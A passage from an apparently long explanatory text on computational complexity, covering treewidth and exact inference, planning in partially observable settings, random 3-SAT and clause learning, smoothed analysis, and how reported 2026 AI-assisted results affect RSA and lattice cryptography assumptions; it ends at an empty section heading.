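| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 722 | 10 | 2,048 |
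| Chain | 10,000 | 39,998 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 × 100 grid | 10,000 | 79,202 | 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

The small grid needs about 200,000 table entries in total, which a computer can calculate in a fraction of a second. The large grid is infeasible for this method, although its description is only twice as long as a chain's with the same number of variables. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) reports that engineers try to keep treewidth low by giving each variable few parents. This isn't enough, because the large grid has high treewidth even though none of its variables has more than two parents. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs use heuristics. A poor order slows the calculation but doesn't make the answer wrong.

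Parameterized complexity is the study of how running time depends on a second number *k* as well as on the input length *n*. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time *f*(*k*) · *n*ᶜ, where *f* can grow quickly but the power *c* is the same for every *k*. Inference with yes-or-no variables is fixed-parameter tractable when *k* is the treewidth, because elimination takes about *n* · 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps. Finding *k* people who are all friends with each other among *n* Facebook users takes about *n*ᵏ steps if we try every group. For *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, elimination takes about two million steps and the group search takes about 10³⁰. If FPT ≠ W[1], as conjectured, the Facebook problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in the group size.

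Whether a small parameter makes exact inference feasible depends on which parameter it is. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) proves that inference parameterized by the number of variables is complete for a class that relates to W[1] as PP does to NP. Ten variables with 1,000 values each have 10³⁰ joint values, and probably no method always avoids a running time of that kind. Low treewidth alone is not enough for finding the most probable joint values of some of the variables, which is NP-complete even on polytrees. Kwisthout shows that this problem is tractable when treewidth is low, each variable has few values and the most probable joint values have a high probability.

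### Whether low treewidth is necessary

Kwisthout and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) fails.

Their proof starts from constraint satisfaction. In a school timetable, for example, each exam needs a time slot, and some pairs of exams can't have certain combinations of slots. The corresponding network resembles Cooper's, but with random slots for exams instead of coins, and test nodes for constraints instead of clauses. The AND nodes that combine the tests must not raise the treewidth much. A single AND node with every test as a parent would link all the tests to each other, and even a balanced tree of AND nodes can raise the treewidth a lot. Kwisthout and colleagues therefore arrange the AND nodes along a tree-like decomposition of the original graph, which adds only a constant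 to the treewidth. Dániel Marx had already shown that a fast algorithm for constraint problems of high treewidth would refute ETH, so a fast algorithm for these networks would too.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH with subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. The 2010 theorem is still correct, but it now shows only that efficient inference would refute a hypothesis already known to be false. Low treewidth still makes inference fast, but the argument that no other property of the graph can do so assumed ETH and is now unsupported. The same is true of the claim in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009) that treewidth-based algorithms are in some sense optimal.

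Much of the same conclusion follows from a different conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) states Grohe, Schwentick and Segoufin's theorem that, under this conjecture, constraint satisfaction on a class of graphs takes polynomial time exactly when the class has bounded treewidth. The translation from timetables to networks doesn't use ETH, so it also turns these hard classes into hard families of networks. This argument needs variables with an unlimited number of values, which most models of interest don't have.

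A related argument applies to variables with three values. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, shows that earlier work already rules out three-coloring graphs of treewidth *t* in time 2^*o*(*t*), apart from a polynomial factor, if FPT ≠ W[1]. Here *o*(*t*) is an exponent that grows more slowly than *t*, and a program must be able to compute how large *t* has to be for a given saving. Three-coloring is a constraint problem, so the same translation extends the bound to inference. Under this assumption, an algorithm for all networks can't do much better than variable elimination's exponential dependence on treewidth.

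Under that bound, inference could still be easy on some graphs of high treewidth. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, asked whether it is easy on any family of such graphs. They studied undirected models with yes-or-no variables, in which any link can have a table. Deleting nodes and links and merging linked nodes can turn any graph of large enough treewidth into a large grid, and a large enough grid into any given planar graph (one that can be drawn flat without crossing links). Each of these operations can be reproduced by choosing suitable tables. For instance, a table that forces two variables to be equal has the effect of merging them. Instances already known to be hard can therefore be encoded in every family of graphs with growing treewidth.

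Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that inference takes more than polynomial time in the treewidth on every such family. They assumed that polynomial-time methods can't solve all NP problems, even with a separate program for each input length. They also assumed that the treewidth needed to guarantee that a graph contains a grid grows only polynomially with the grid's side, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy proved in the 2010s. *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for certain optimization problems with yes-or-no variables, assuming that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in NP. Treewidth doesn't have to be bounded for exact inference to be feasible, however. With yes-or-no variables and treewidth that grows like log₂ *n*, elimination takes on the order of *n*² steps.

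The older belief that exact inference on the worst networks takes nearly exponential time can also rest on the Satisfiability Hypothesis in place of ETH. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 that satisfiability takes more than 2^(*L*^(1−ε)) steps on inputs of length *L*, for every fixed ε above zero. The new 3-SAT algorithms aren't fast enough to refute this. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extend the bound to other problems through reductions that lengthen the input only a little. Cooper's reduction qualifies because it turns *n* variables and *m* clauses into *n* + 2*m* − 1 nodes. Under this hypothesis, exact inference on *N* nodes can't always finish in 2^(*N*^0.99) steps.

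These lower bounds all allow arbitrary table entries, so inference in a network of high treewidth can still be easy if its tables have a special form. Suppose each of many detectors reports whether the number of heads among three coins is odd. The reports are linear equations modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves them in about *n*³ steps, whatever the treewidth. If each detector instead reports whether its three coins satisfy a clause, the problem is 3-SAT.

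*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) identifies component-caching programs, such as sharpSAT and d4, as the practical standard for counting satisfying assignments exactly. These programs fix a few variables, split the formula when it falls into parts that share no variables, and store each part's count for reuse. They exploit independence that appears only after some variables are fixed, which the treewidth of the original graph doesn't measure.

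### Sensors that reveal the state

In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis gave hardness proofs for agents that can't see the state, the simpler of which uses an agent that observes nothing. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, studied the case where every observation is at least somewhat informative.

They measure this with a number γ. Let the distance between two distributions be the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. A sensor is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs about the state, the predicted distributions of observations are at least γ times as far apart as the beliefs:

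‖O*b* − O*b*′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖*b* − *b*′‖₁

Here O*b* is the distribution of observations that an agent with belief *b* expects. In the tiger problem, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, so γ = 0.7. An agent that is 90% sure the tiger is on the left expects a sound from the left with probability 0.78, compared with 0.5 for an undecided agent. In L1 distance, their beliefs are 0.8 apart and their predictions are 0.56 apart, a ratio of 0.7. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2.

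γ can be 0 even when the sensor can tell any two states apart. Suppose two lamps can each be on or off, and the sensor picks one at random and reports which lamp it picked and whether it is on. Each of the four states produces its own pattern of reports. But an agent that believes the lamps match, with both on or both off equally likely, expects all four possible reports equally often. So does an agent that believes they differ, with either lamp equally likely to be the one that is on. A single report can't help decide between these beliefs, so γ = 0.

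When γ is above zero, old information soon has little effect on an agent's belief. Suppose one agent starts out undecided about where the tiger is and another is 90% sure it is on the left. Once both have heard three more sounds from the left than from the right, they are 99.5% and 99.9% sure it is on the left. Golowich and colleagues prove that if one agent starts with the correct belief over *S* states and another starts with all *S* states equally likely, the expected distance between their beliefs after *t* steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ · *S*. The bound holds however the state changes between observations.

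A planner can therefore ignore all but a recent window of actions and observations. It treats each possible window as a state of an ordinary MDP, computes an approximate belief from it as if all states had been equally likely when the window began, and works backward from the horizon. The window's length grows with the logarithm of the number of states, the horizon and the accuracy required, so for fixed γ the running time is quasipolynomial. The method is still far from practical. With γ = 1/2 and 100 states, the formula gives a window of 143 steps to bring the distance between beliefs below 0.01. With two actions and 100 possible observations, there are about 10³²⁹ such windows.

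Golowich and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can be substantially faster, and that planning remains hard if the sensor only has to distinguish pairs of states. Both proofs assumed ETH, so they no longer establish these results, and a polynomial-time algorithm for observable POMDPs may exist. Brunner and colleagues' method allows subexponential-time reductions, so the Satisfiability Hypothesis may restore a slightly weaker bound. However, their list of recovered bounds doesn't include one for POMDPs.

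### Guessing the state

Observability fails if two places look exactly alike, as in the row of four cells where the robot recognizes only the goal. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replace observability with a weaker condition. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from one observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the row of cells, the robot can name the goal when it is there and otherwise guess one of the other three cells at random, so ρ = 1/3. The lamp sensor, with γ = 0, has ρ = 1/2.

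If each guess has probability ρ = 1/3 of being right, the chance that at least one of the last 12 was right is above 99%. If the agent knew which guess was the most recent correct one, it could compute its belief from the actions and observations since then and forget everything earlier. Because it doesn't know, it tracks a probability for each of the 12 possible times. This keeps its summary of the past short, even though its belief can depend on the whole history. The planner rounds the probabilities to a fine scale, so it has only finitely many summaries to work through by dynamic programming. For a fixed ρ, this takes quasipolynomial time to find a policy within any chosen error of the best.

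The new condition covers several older ones. Every observable POMDP is decodable. So is any POMDP in which each observation can come from at most *m* states, and its ρ is at least 1/*m*. The new condition is also easier to check, because linear programming finds the best possible ρ for a sensor in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard.

Other tractable classes restrict what is hidden or how it changes. If the initial state and the effects of actions are certain, the agent always knows the state without observing it. If the hidden part never changes and has only two possible values, such as the rate at which the landlord's house becomes shabby, a single probability is enough to represent the agent's uncertainty.

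Decodability is hard to satisfy when there are many states. The success rates of the guesses can't add up to more than the number of possible observations, so ρ is at most that number divided by the number of states. For a lock with 10,000 combinations that only opens or stays shut, ρ is at most 1/5,000. ρ can be small even when each sensor is good. If an agent reads each of 30 switches correctly 85% of the time, it gets them all right with probability 0.85³⁰, or about 0.008. The algorithm has 1/ρ in its exponent, which here is about 130. If the switches don't affect one another, the agent can track each separately, but this relies on the structure of the network as well as on the sensors.

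### How structured the world is

Dobson and colleagues remark that real-world problems often have more rigid structure than worst-case ones. A common form of this claim is that physical things mostly affect their neighbors. This locality keeps a model short, but it doesn't ensure that exact inference is feasible, since the 100 × 100 grid is just as local as the chain. Tables grow faster in three dimensions, where sweeping through a block of 10 × 10 × 10 cells layer by layer takes tables over about 100 variables. Local influences also spread with time, so an exact belief about 30 interacting features may eventually need a table over all 30. Limiting each action to a few features doesn't make planning easy either, since STRIPS tasks stay PSPACE-complete even when each action involves at most three.

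Hierarchy helps more. Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems consist of parts with strong interactions inside them and weak ones between them. Suppose 100 machines with ten variables each stand in a line, and each affects the next through a single variable. Eliminating one machine at a time requires tables over at most about 12 variables, so eliminating all 1,000 variables takes a few million steps. But weak links count as much toward treewidth as strong ones. If every machine slightly affects every other, the exact calculation becomes infeasible, although ignoring the weak links may give a good approximation.

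The claim that sensors soon reveal hidden facts is only sometimes true. A hungry baby cries, and a lost driver comes to a street sign, but some infections cause no symptoms for years, a broken backup generator looks fine until the power fails, and people can conceal their intentions. An agent also doesn't always need sensors that reveal hidden facts. Battleship has about 30 billion possible ship layouts, and a shot usually reveals only a hit or a miss, which puts the game far outside the useful range of the decodability theorem. Yet people play it tolerably well. The known conditions are sufficient for near-optimal planning, but a problem that doesn't meet them may still be easy.

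Some of the structure is man-made. Golowich and colleagues point out that an engineer often can't change how a system behaves but can add better sensors. Numbers on identical doors similarly help people tell them apart. An agent that can alter its surroundings can therefore make its later problems easier, though doing so takes time or other resources.

The low treewidth of many networks in use is weak evidence about the world, because engineers keep networks sparse so that their software can run. A better test would learn networks from data without penalizing treewidth, and check whether treewidth levels off as variables are added. If it keeps growing, researchers could test whether sparser networks lead to worse decisions on new data. For sensors, researchers could calculate ρ from calibration data. They could also run two trackers with different initial beliefs on the same recordings, count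 the steps until they agree, and repeat this with finer maps. If the number of steps grows logarithmically with the number of states, that would support short-memory planning. Dobson and colleagues construct a POMDP in which it grows at least linearly, so logarithmic growth isn't guaranteed even when observations are informative by a slightly different measure. Researchers would have to choose the test problems before knowing whether software can solve them, since problems that people already model successfully are likely to be the structured ones.

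## Random instances and instances made hard on purpose

Even without helpful structure, an agent can do well if hard instances are so rare that it never meets one. How rare they are depends on where the agent's problems come from. Random noise can turn a carefully tuned hard instance into an easy one, but people who want to keep secrets deliberately create large numbers of hard instances.

### Hard on average

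A problem is hard on average for a given source of random instances if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of them. This is a stronger property than worst-case hardness, as Russell Impagliazzo explains in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995).

Whether a problem is hard on average can depend entirely on how its instances are generated. Around 1980, Allen Goldberg reported that a simple program can decide whether a random formula is satisfiable in polynomial time on average. John Franco and Marvin Paull then showed that Goldberg's formulas were so easy that a few random guesses would usually satisfy them.

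A general theory of average-case hardness exists, but the survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes that researchers have not found the right techniques for applying it to natural problems and distributions. Most evidence about ordinary random instances therefore comes from experiments.

### Random 3-SAT

To make a random 3-SAT formula, one picks three variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability 1/2. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, ran a standard backtracking program on many such formulas and counted its steps. Formulas with few or many clauses per variable were easy. The hardest had about 4.3 clauses per variable, and about half of the formulas at that ratio were satisfiable. Later estimates of this ratio for very large formulas are near 4.27.

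A short calculation shows roughly where the change should come. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has on average 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments. For 50 variables:

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of satisfying assignments | Typical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.8 billion | Satisfiable, easy |
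| 214 | 4.28 | 438 | Satisfiable about half the time, hard |
| 300 | 6 | 0.0045 | Unsatisfiable, easier |

The average number of solutions falls below 1 only at about 5.19 clauses per variable. Formulas usually become unsatisfiable well before that, but a minority with very many solutions keeps the average up. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes new work on the limiting thresholds.

With few clauses per variable, almost any early guess leaves some way to satisfy the rest, while with many, a wrong guess soon leads to a contradiction. Near 4.27 clauses per variable, the program may need a long search to rule out a wrong early guess.

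Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions where random problems are usually easy but sometimes extraordinarily hard. Some of this difficulty comes from bad luck during the search. The handbook chapter *Randomness and Structure* describes backtracking programs whose running times have heavy tails, meaning that very long runs are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. A program can often avoid these long runs by restarting early with different random choices.

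Near the threshold, finding a solution can be much easier than proving that there is none. In 2002, the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method that finds solutions to random formulas with a million variables and 4.2 clauses per variable. At about the same time, Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen's program needed weeks to prove that formulas with 700 variables were unsatisfiable.

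### Clause learning

Most SAT solvers for practical problems learn new clauses from their mistakes. Suppose a host has these rules for a party:

- If Ann comes, Bob and Carol come.
- If Bob and Carol both come, Dan comes.
- Bob and Dan can't both come.

The solver guesses whether each of 20 other guests comes, then guesses that Ann comes. The rules force it to add Bob, Carol and Dan, which breaks the last rule. It traces the contradiction back to the guess about Ann alone, so it adds the clause "Ann doesn't come" and never tries that guess again. A plain backtracking program could rediscover the same contradiction for each of the roughly one million combinations of the other 20 guests.

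Solvers of this kind handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables, such as those that engineers use to check chip designs. Planning programs use them too, by writing "there is a plan of at most *k* steps" as a formula. KIT (2026), the German university whose solver Mallob won two tracks of the 2026 SAT Competition, gives these results:

| Track | Processor cores | Time limit per input | Inputs the winner solved |
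|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The cloud track allowed 32 times as much total processor time per input as the main track, but its winner solved only 25 more inputs. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the main track must also supply a certificate for every answer, including a proof when they report that a formula is unsatisfiable.

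The results don't show what share of practical problems is easy, because the organizers filter the inputs. Under the rules of the SAT Competition (2026), each team in the main track submits 20 new formulas. At least ten must take MiniSat, an old solver, more than a minute to solve but take the team's own solver no more than an hour.

Clause learning cannot solve some small formulas in a practical amount of time. One such formula uses only 420 variables to encode the false claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. Clause learning works by resolution, which combines two clauses into a new one, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof that such a formula is false grows exponentially with the number of holes. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that for random unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables, the shortest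 proof grows exponentially with the number of variables, although the growth is slower at higher ratios.

These lower bounds apply only to resolution. The pigeons are interchangeable, so a program that recognizes symmetry can treat most possible arrangements as one. The winner of the main track in 2026 combined Kissat, a clause-learning solver, with satsuma, a program that looks for symmetries.

### Noise and the simplex method

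The simplex method for linear programming has been fast in practice since the 1940s, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed programs that make it exponentially slow. With three variables, none of them negative, the task is to maximize 100*x* + 10*y* + *z* subject to:

- *x* ≤ 1
- 20*x* + *y* ≤ 100
- 200*x* + 20*y* + *z* ≤ 10,000

These inequalities define a region with eight corners. Under Dantzig's rule, the method at each step increases the variable with the largest gain per unit. It starts at zero and visits all the corners, with values of 0, 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100, 9,900 and 10,000. It could have reached the last corner in one step by increasing *z*. The corresponding program with 100 variables takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps.

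In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why nobody meets such programs by accident. Their approach, smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose any instance *x* and then adds a little random noise *g*, scaled by σ. The smoothed running time is the worst average that the adversary can achieve:

maxₓ E[*T*(*x* + σ*g*)]

Here *T* is the number of steps and E is the average over the noise. Spielman and Teng proved that this quantity grows only polynomially with the size of the program and with 1/σ for one version of the simplex method, which follows the outline of the region's two-dimensional shadow. The shadow can have exponentially many corners only if the inequalities are arranged very precisely, and noise destroys that arrangement.

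When an agent estimates its rewards and probabilities from measurements, the estimates already contain some of this noise. But noise makes a problem easier only if the difficulty depends on exact numbers. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Teng showed that finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game most likely remains hard even with noise in the payoffs. In a Bayesian network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, the difficulty comes from the pattern of links, so small changes to the probabilities in its tables need not remove it.

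### Hard instances with known answers

An agent can look for instances that its rivals can't solve. To protect a secret, it needs to produce hard instances quickly while knowing their solutions, which one-way functions make possible. A function *f* is one-way if a computer can calculate *f*(*x*) in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm, given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate.

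If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, because a computer can check a guess for *x* by calculating *f*(*x*), which makes searching for the right guess an NP problem (Andrews, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, lecture notes, 2011). But nobody has proved that P ≠ NP is enough for one-way functions to exist. NP-hardness guarantees only that hard instances exist, without providing a quick way to find them or to know their answers.

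Random 3-SAT shows how the second requirement can fail. Formulas near the threshold seem hard, but whoever generates one at random doesn't know whether it has a solution. Choosing an assignment first and keeping only the random clauses it satisfies guarantees a solution, but the clauses can then reveal the assignment. Of the eight ways to negate the variables in a clause, the chosen assignment satisfies seven, and a given literal agrees with the assignment in four of those. Each variable therefore appears in the form that matches the assignment 4/7 of the time. With 100 clauses per variable, each variable appears about 300 times, and setting each one to match its more frequent form gets about 99% of them right.

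### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo describes the possibilities through a contest between the young Carl Friedrich Gauss and his teacher, Grouse. Grouse wants to embarrass Gauss in class with problems Gauss can't solve, but must be able to show the class the answers afterwards.

| World | What is true there | Can Grouse defeat Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as useful | No, because Gauss can find any answer that Grouse can check |
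| Heuristica | NP problems have hard instances, but these are hard to find | Only by spending about as long on finding a problem as Gauss spends on solving it |
| Pessiland | Random instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Grouse can pose hard problems but doesn't know the answers either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Yes |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Yes, and Grouse can agree on the answer with a favorite student while Gauss listens |

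A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. In Heuristica, intractability would hardly matter to an agent, since hard instances would almost never turn up and nobody could produce them efficiently. In Pessiland, problems are often hard, but nobody can use that hardness to keep information secret. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, ranks Pessiland as the worst of the five.

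Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass found a problem whose average-case difficulty determines whether secure cryptography is possible, as Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) explains. The problem is to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, while most strings have none much shorter than themselves. One-way functions, which secure cryptography requires, exist if and only if this problem is hard on average. A proof that every problem in NP is easy on average if this one is would rule out Pessiland.

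### Factoring as Bayesian inference

Cryptography gives an example of inference that is hard on average. In RSA, a public-key system from 1977, the owner of a key picks two large random primes and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it is easy only for someone who knows the primes.

A Bayesian network can represent the multiplication of two numbers, *p* and *q*. Each bit of *p* and *q* is a node set by a fair coin flip. Further nodes multiply the numbers by the schoolbook method, with an AND node for each pair of bits and small nodes that add the columns and carry. The last nodes hold the bits of the product.

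With three bits each, *p* and *q* can be anything from 0 to 7, so there are 64 equally likely pairs. If the agent observes that the product is 15, only 3 × 5 and 5 × 3 remain. The probability that each bit is 1, from the highest bit to the lowest, is then:

| Evidence | Bits of *p* | Bits of *q* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| The product is 15 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
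| The product is 15 and the highest bit of *p* is 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

The second row does not determine which factor comes first. Adding one more bit to the evidence fixes the order, and the last row gives *p* = 101 in binary (5) and *q* = 011 (3).

For a 2048-bit key, *p* and *q* have 1,024 bits each, and the network has about three million nodes, each with at most three parents. A computer could build it in seconds. An algorithm for exact inference on all networks would find the primes after about a thousand queries. So would any method that always estimates conditional probabilities with an error below 1/2, because the agent can fix the bits one at a time, just as it can recover a satisfying assignment from such estimates. Sampling is useless here because only two of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible pairs fit the evidence.

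The product determines the primes, so once it is settled which prime is *p*, every bit has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. An agent that can't factor the number can only guess most of the bits, even though it has all the evidence it needs. If it bets on them, it can lose as much as it could in the earlier bets on satisfying assignments.

Breaking RSA may be much easier than inference in general. Factoring is probably not NP-hard, so a fast factoring algorithm would make inference easy in these networks but might not help with others.

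### Models that are hard to learn

An agent may also need to learn the network's tables from data, which can be hard even if inference would be easy once the tables were known. Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch showed this for hidden Markov models in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (2006). A hidden Markov model is a chain of hidden states that each produce an observation, like a POMDP without actions.

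One example is a problem called parity with noise. A process outputs 1,000 fair coin tosses and then one more bit, which indicates whether the number of heads in a secret subset of the tosses was odd. This last bit is wrong with probability 10%. A hidden Markov model with about 2,000 states can produce this data, because it needs to store only its position in the sequence and whether the number of heads so far in the subset is odd.

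An agent that knows the subset can predict the last bit with 90% accuracy. Without the noise, an agent could find the subset by solving linear equations from little more than 1,000 sequences. The noise makes about a tenth of the equations wrong, so the chance that a given 1,000 are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The fastest known algorithms for the general problem take only slightly less than exponential time. If parity with noise is as hard as it seems, no efficient method learns all hidden Markov models.

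Mossel and Roch also found a large class of models that are easy to learn. It excludes models in which, roughly speaking, some hidden states can't be told apart from the observations. In the parity example, the coin tosses look the same whether the count so far is odd or even.

### Weak keys and weak assumptions

A cryptographic system can fail because its keys are weak, as when RSA keys are too short, or because the problem behind it is easier than people assumed. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. Eisele (2026) recounts in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the software factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days. The computation used about 30 years of processor time. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged that ordinary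 computers still could not break 2048-bit keys.

The standard estimate for the number field sieve, the fastest published method for numbers of this size, shows why:

exp(1.92 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, or about 900 processor-years at Weis's speed. A 2048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one, or about a trillion processor-years. According to Scientific American, RSA in practice uses keys of at least about 2,000 bits.

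In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to attack older 1024-bit RSA keys with less work. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one result makes it easier to forge signatures and the other makes it easier to factor keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. Long keys can also be weak if the devices that generate them have poor sources of randomness, because two devices may then pick the same prime. For example, 15 = 3 × 5 and 21 = 3 × 7 share the factor 3. Euclid's method finds a shared factor almost at once, even when the numbers are very long. In 2012, Nadia Heninger and colleagues used this method to recover the private keys of many internet devices.

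On November 25, Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic that an algorithm can factor every number within a time bound of the same general form as the sieve's. The best earlier proof, from 1992, gave a much weaker bound. The new result does not show that factoring large, well-chosen numbers is easy. The sieve already seemed to run about that fast, although nobody had proved that it always does. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, calls the result a theoretical advance and no practical threat.

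The assumptions themselves came into doubt a week later, on December 2, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a December 5 statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the affected systems or publish their methods. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (the other main kind of public-key system) is affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The September and November judgments that 2048-bit RSA is secure are therefore no longer conclusive.

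Knodel (2026) stresses in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a hardness assumption is different from breaking a system in use. But a secret may have to be kept for decades, and the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

### The lattice assumptions

The replacements for RSA are designed to resist quantum computers as well. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, and estimates of how large it would need to be have been falling. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives a 2012 estimate of a billion qubits for a 2048-bit key and a 2019 estimate of 20 million, then lowers the figure by a factor of 20.

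The leading replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. Many of them rely on learning with errors, a problem that resembles parity with noise but uses remainders after division by a larger number instead of odd and even. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for random instances of this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems in every case. No such link between worst-case and average-case hardness is known for NP-complete problems. But those lattice approximation problems are probably not NP-hard, so P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to make the replacements secure.

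Standard systems add a repeating algebraic structure to the lattice to keep keys short, but it has turned out to help attackers. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quasipolynomial quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is far slower than earlier ones against the systems that NIST, the US standards institute, has approved. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest of them. The group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time and use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

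A newer signature scheme called HAWK, which relies on a different lattice problem, fared worse. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers, working with the model Mythos Preview, found an attack that halves the scheme's effective key size. Such a halving would, for example, reduce an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK was still a candidate in a NIST competition, which is meant to expose such flaws before anyone depends on the schemes.

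### Secrets that a more capable agent couldn't compute

A far more capable agent could look for better algorithms as well as run existing ones faster. What it could never compute depends on which conjectures are true:

| Protection | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| One-time pad | No conjecture, but the key must be random, secret, as long as the message and never reused |
| Ciphers with a shared 256-bit key | The particular cipher has no shortcut, which for ciphers in general requires one-way functions |
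| Lattice-based public keys | Learning with errors, or its structured version, is hard on average, even for quantum computers |
| RSA and elliptic curves | Factoring or a related problem is hard on average, which fails for large quantum computers and has been in doubt for ordinary ones since December 2026 |

A one-time pad flips each bit of the message or leaves it alone, according to a fair coin toss that only the sender and the receiver know. The encrypted text gives a perfect optimizer no reason to change its beliefs about the message's contents, so unlimited computing power doesn't help. The agent lacks the information it needs to decrypt the message, whereas an RSA public key contains all the information needed to decrypt messages encrypted with it.

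Trying every possible 256-bit shared key means testing about 10⁷⁷ keys, which would take more than 10³⁹ years at 10³⁰ keys per second. A quantum computer could do the search in about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far too many. But these figures apply only to trial and error, and no one has proved that any such cipher lacks a faster attack. A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would break every system in the table except the one-time pad.

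If a hardness conjecture is true, it limits every agent that computes, however intelligent. But the evidence for most of these conjectures is that people have looked for fast algorithms and failed to find them, and AI systems have now found some that people missed. The evidence is stronger when AI systems have also searched and failed. Anthropic reported no improvement in non-quantum attacks on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on the unstructured ones, and the review group regards this as meaningful support for the security of unstructured lattices.

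## Problem size, constant factors and work done in advance

Weis factored an 896-bit RSA number in ten days, while a 2048-bit number would take about a trillion processor-years by the same method. Complexity classes don't distinguish these two tasks because they describe only how difficulty grows with input size. An agent's abilities also depend on the length of its inputs, on constant factors that the theorems leave out, and on any work it did before receiving the question.

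### Growth and actual cost

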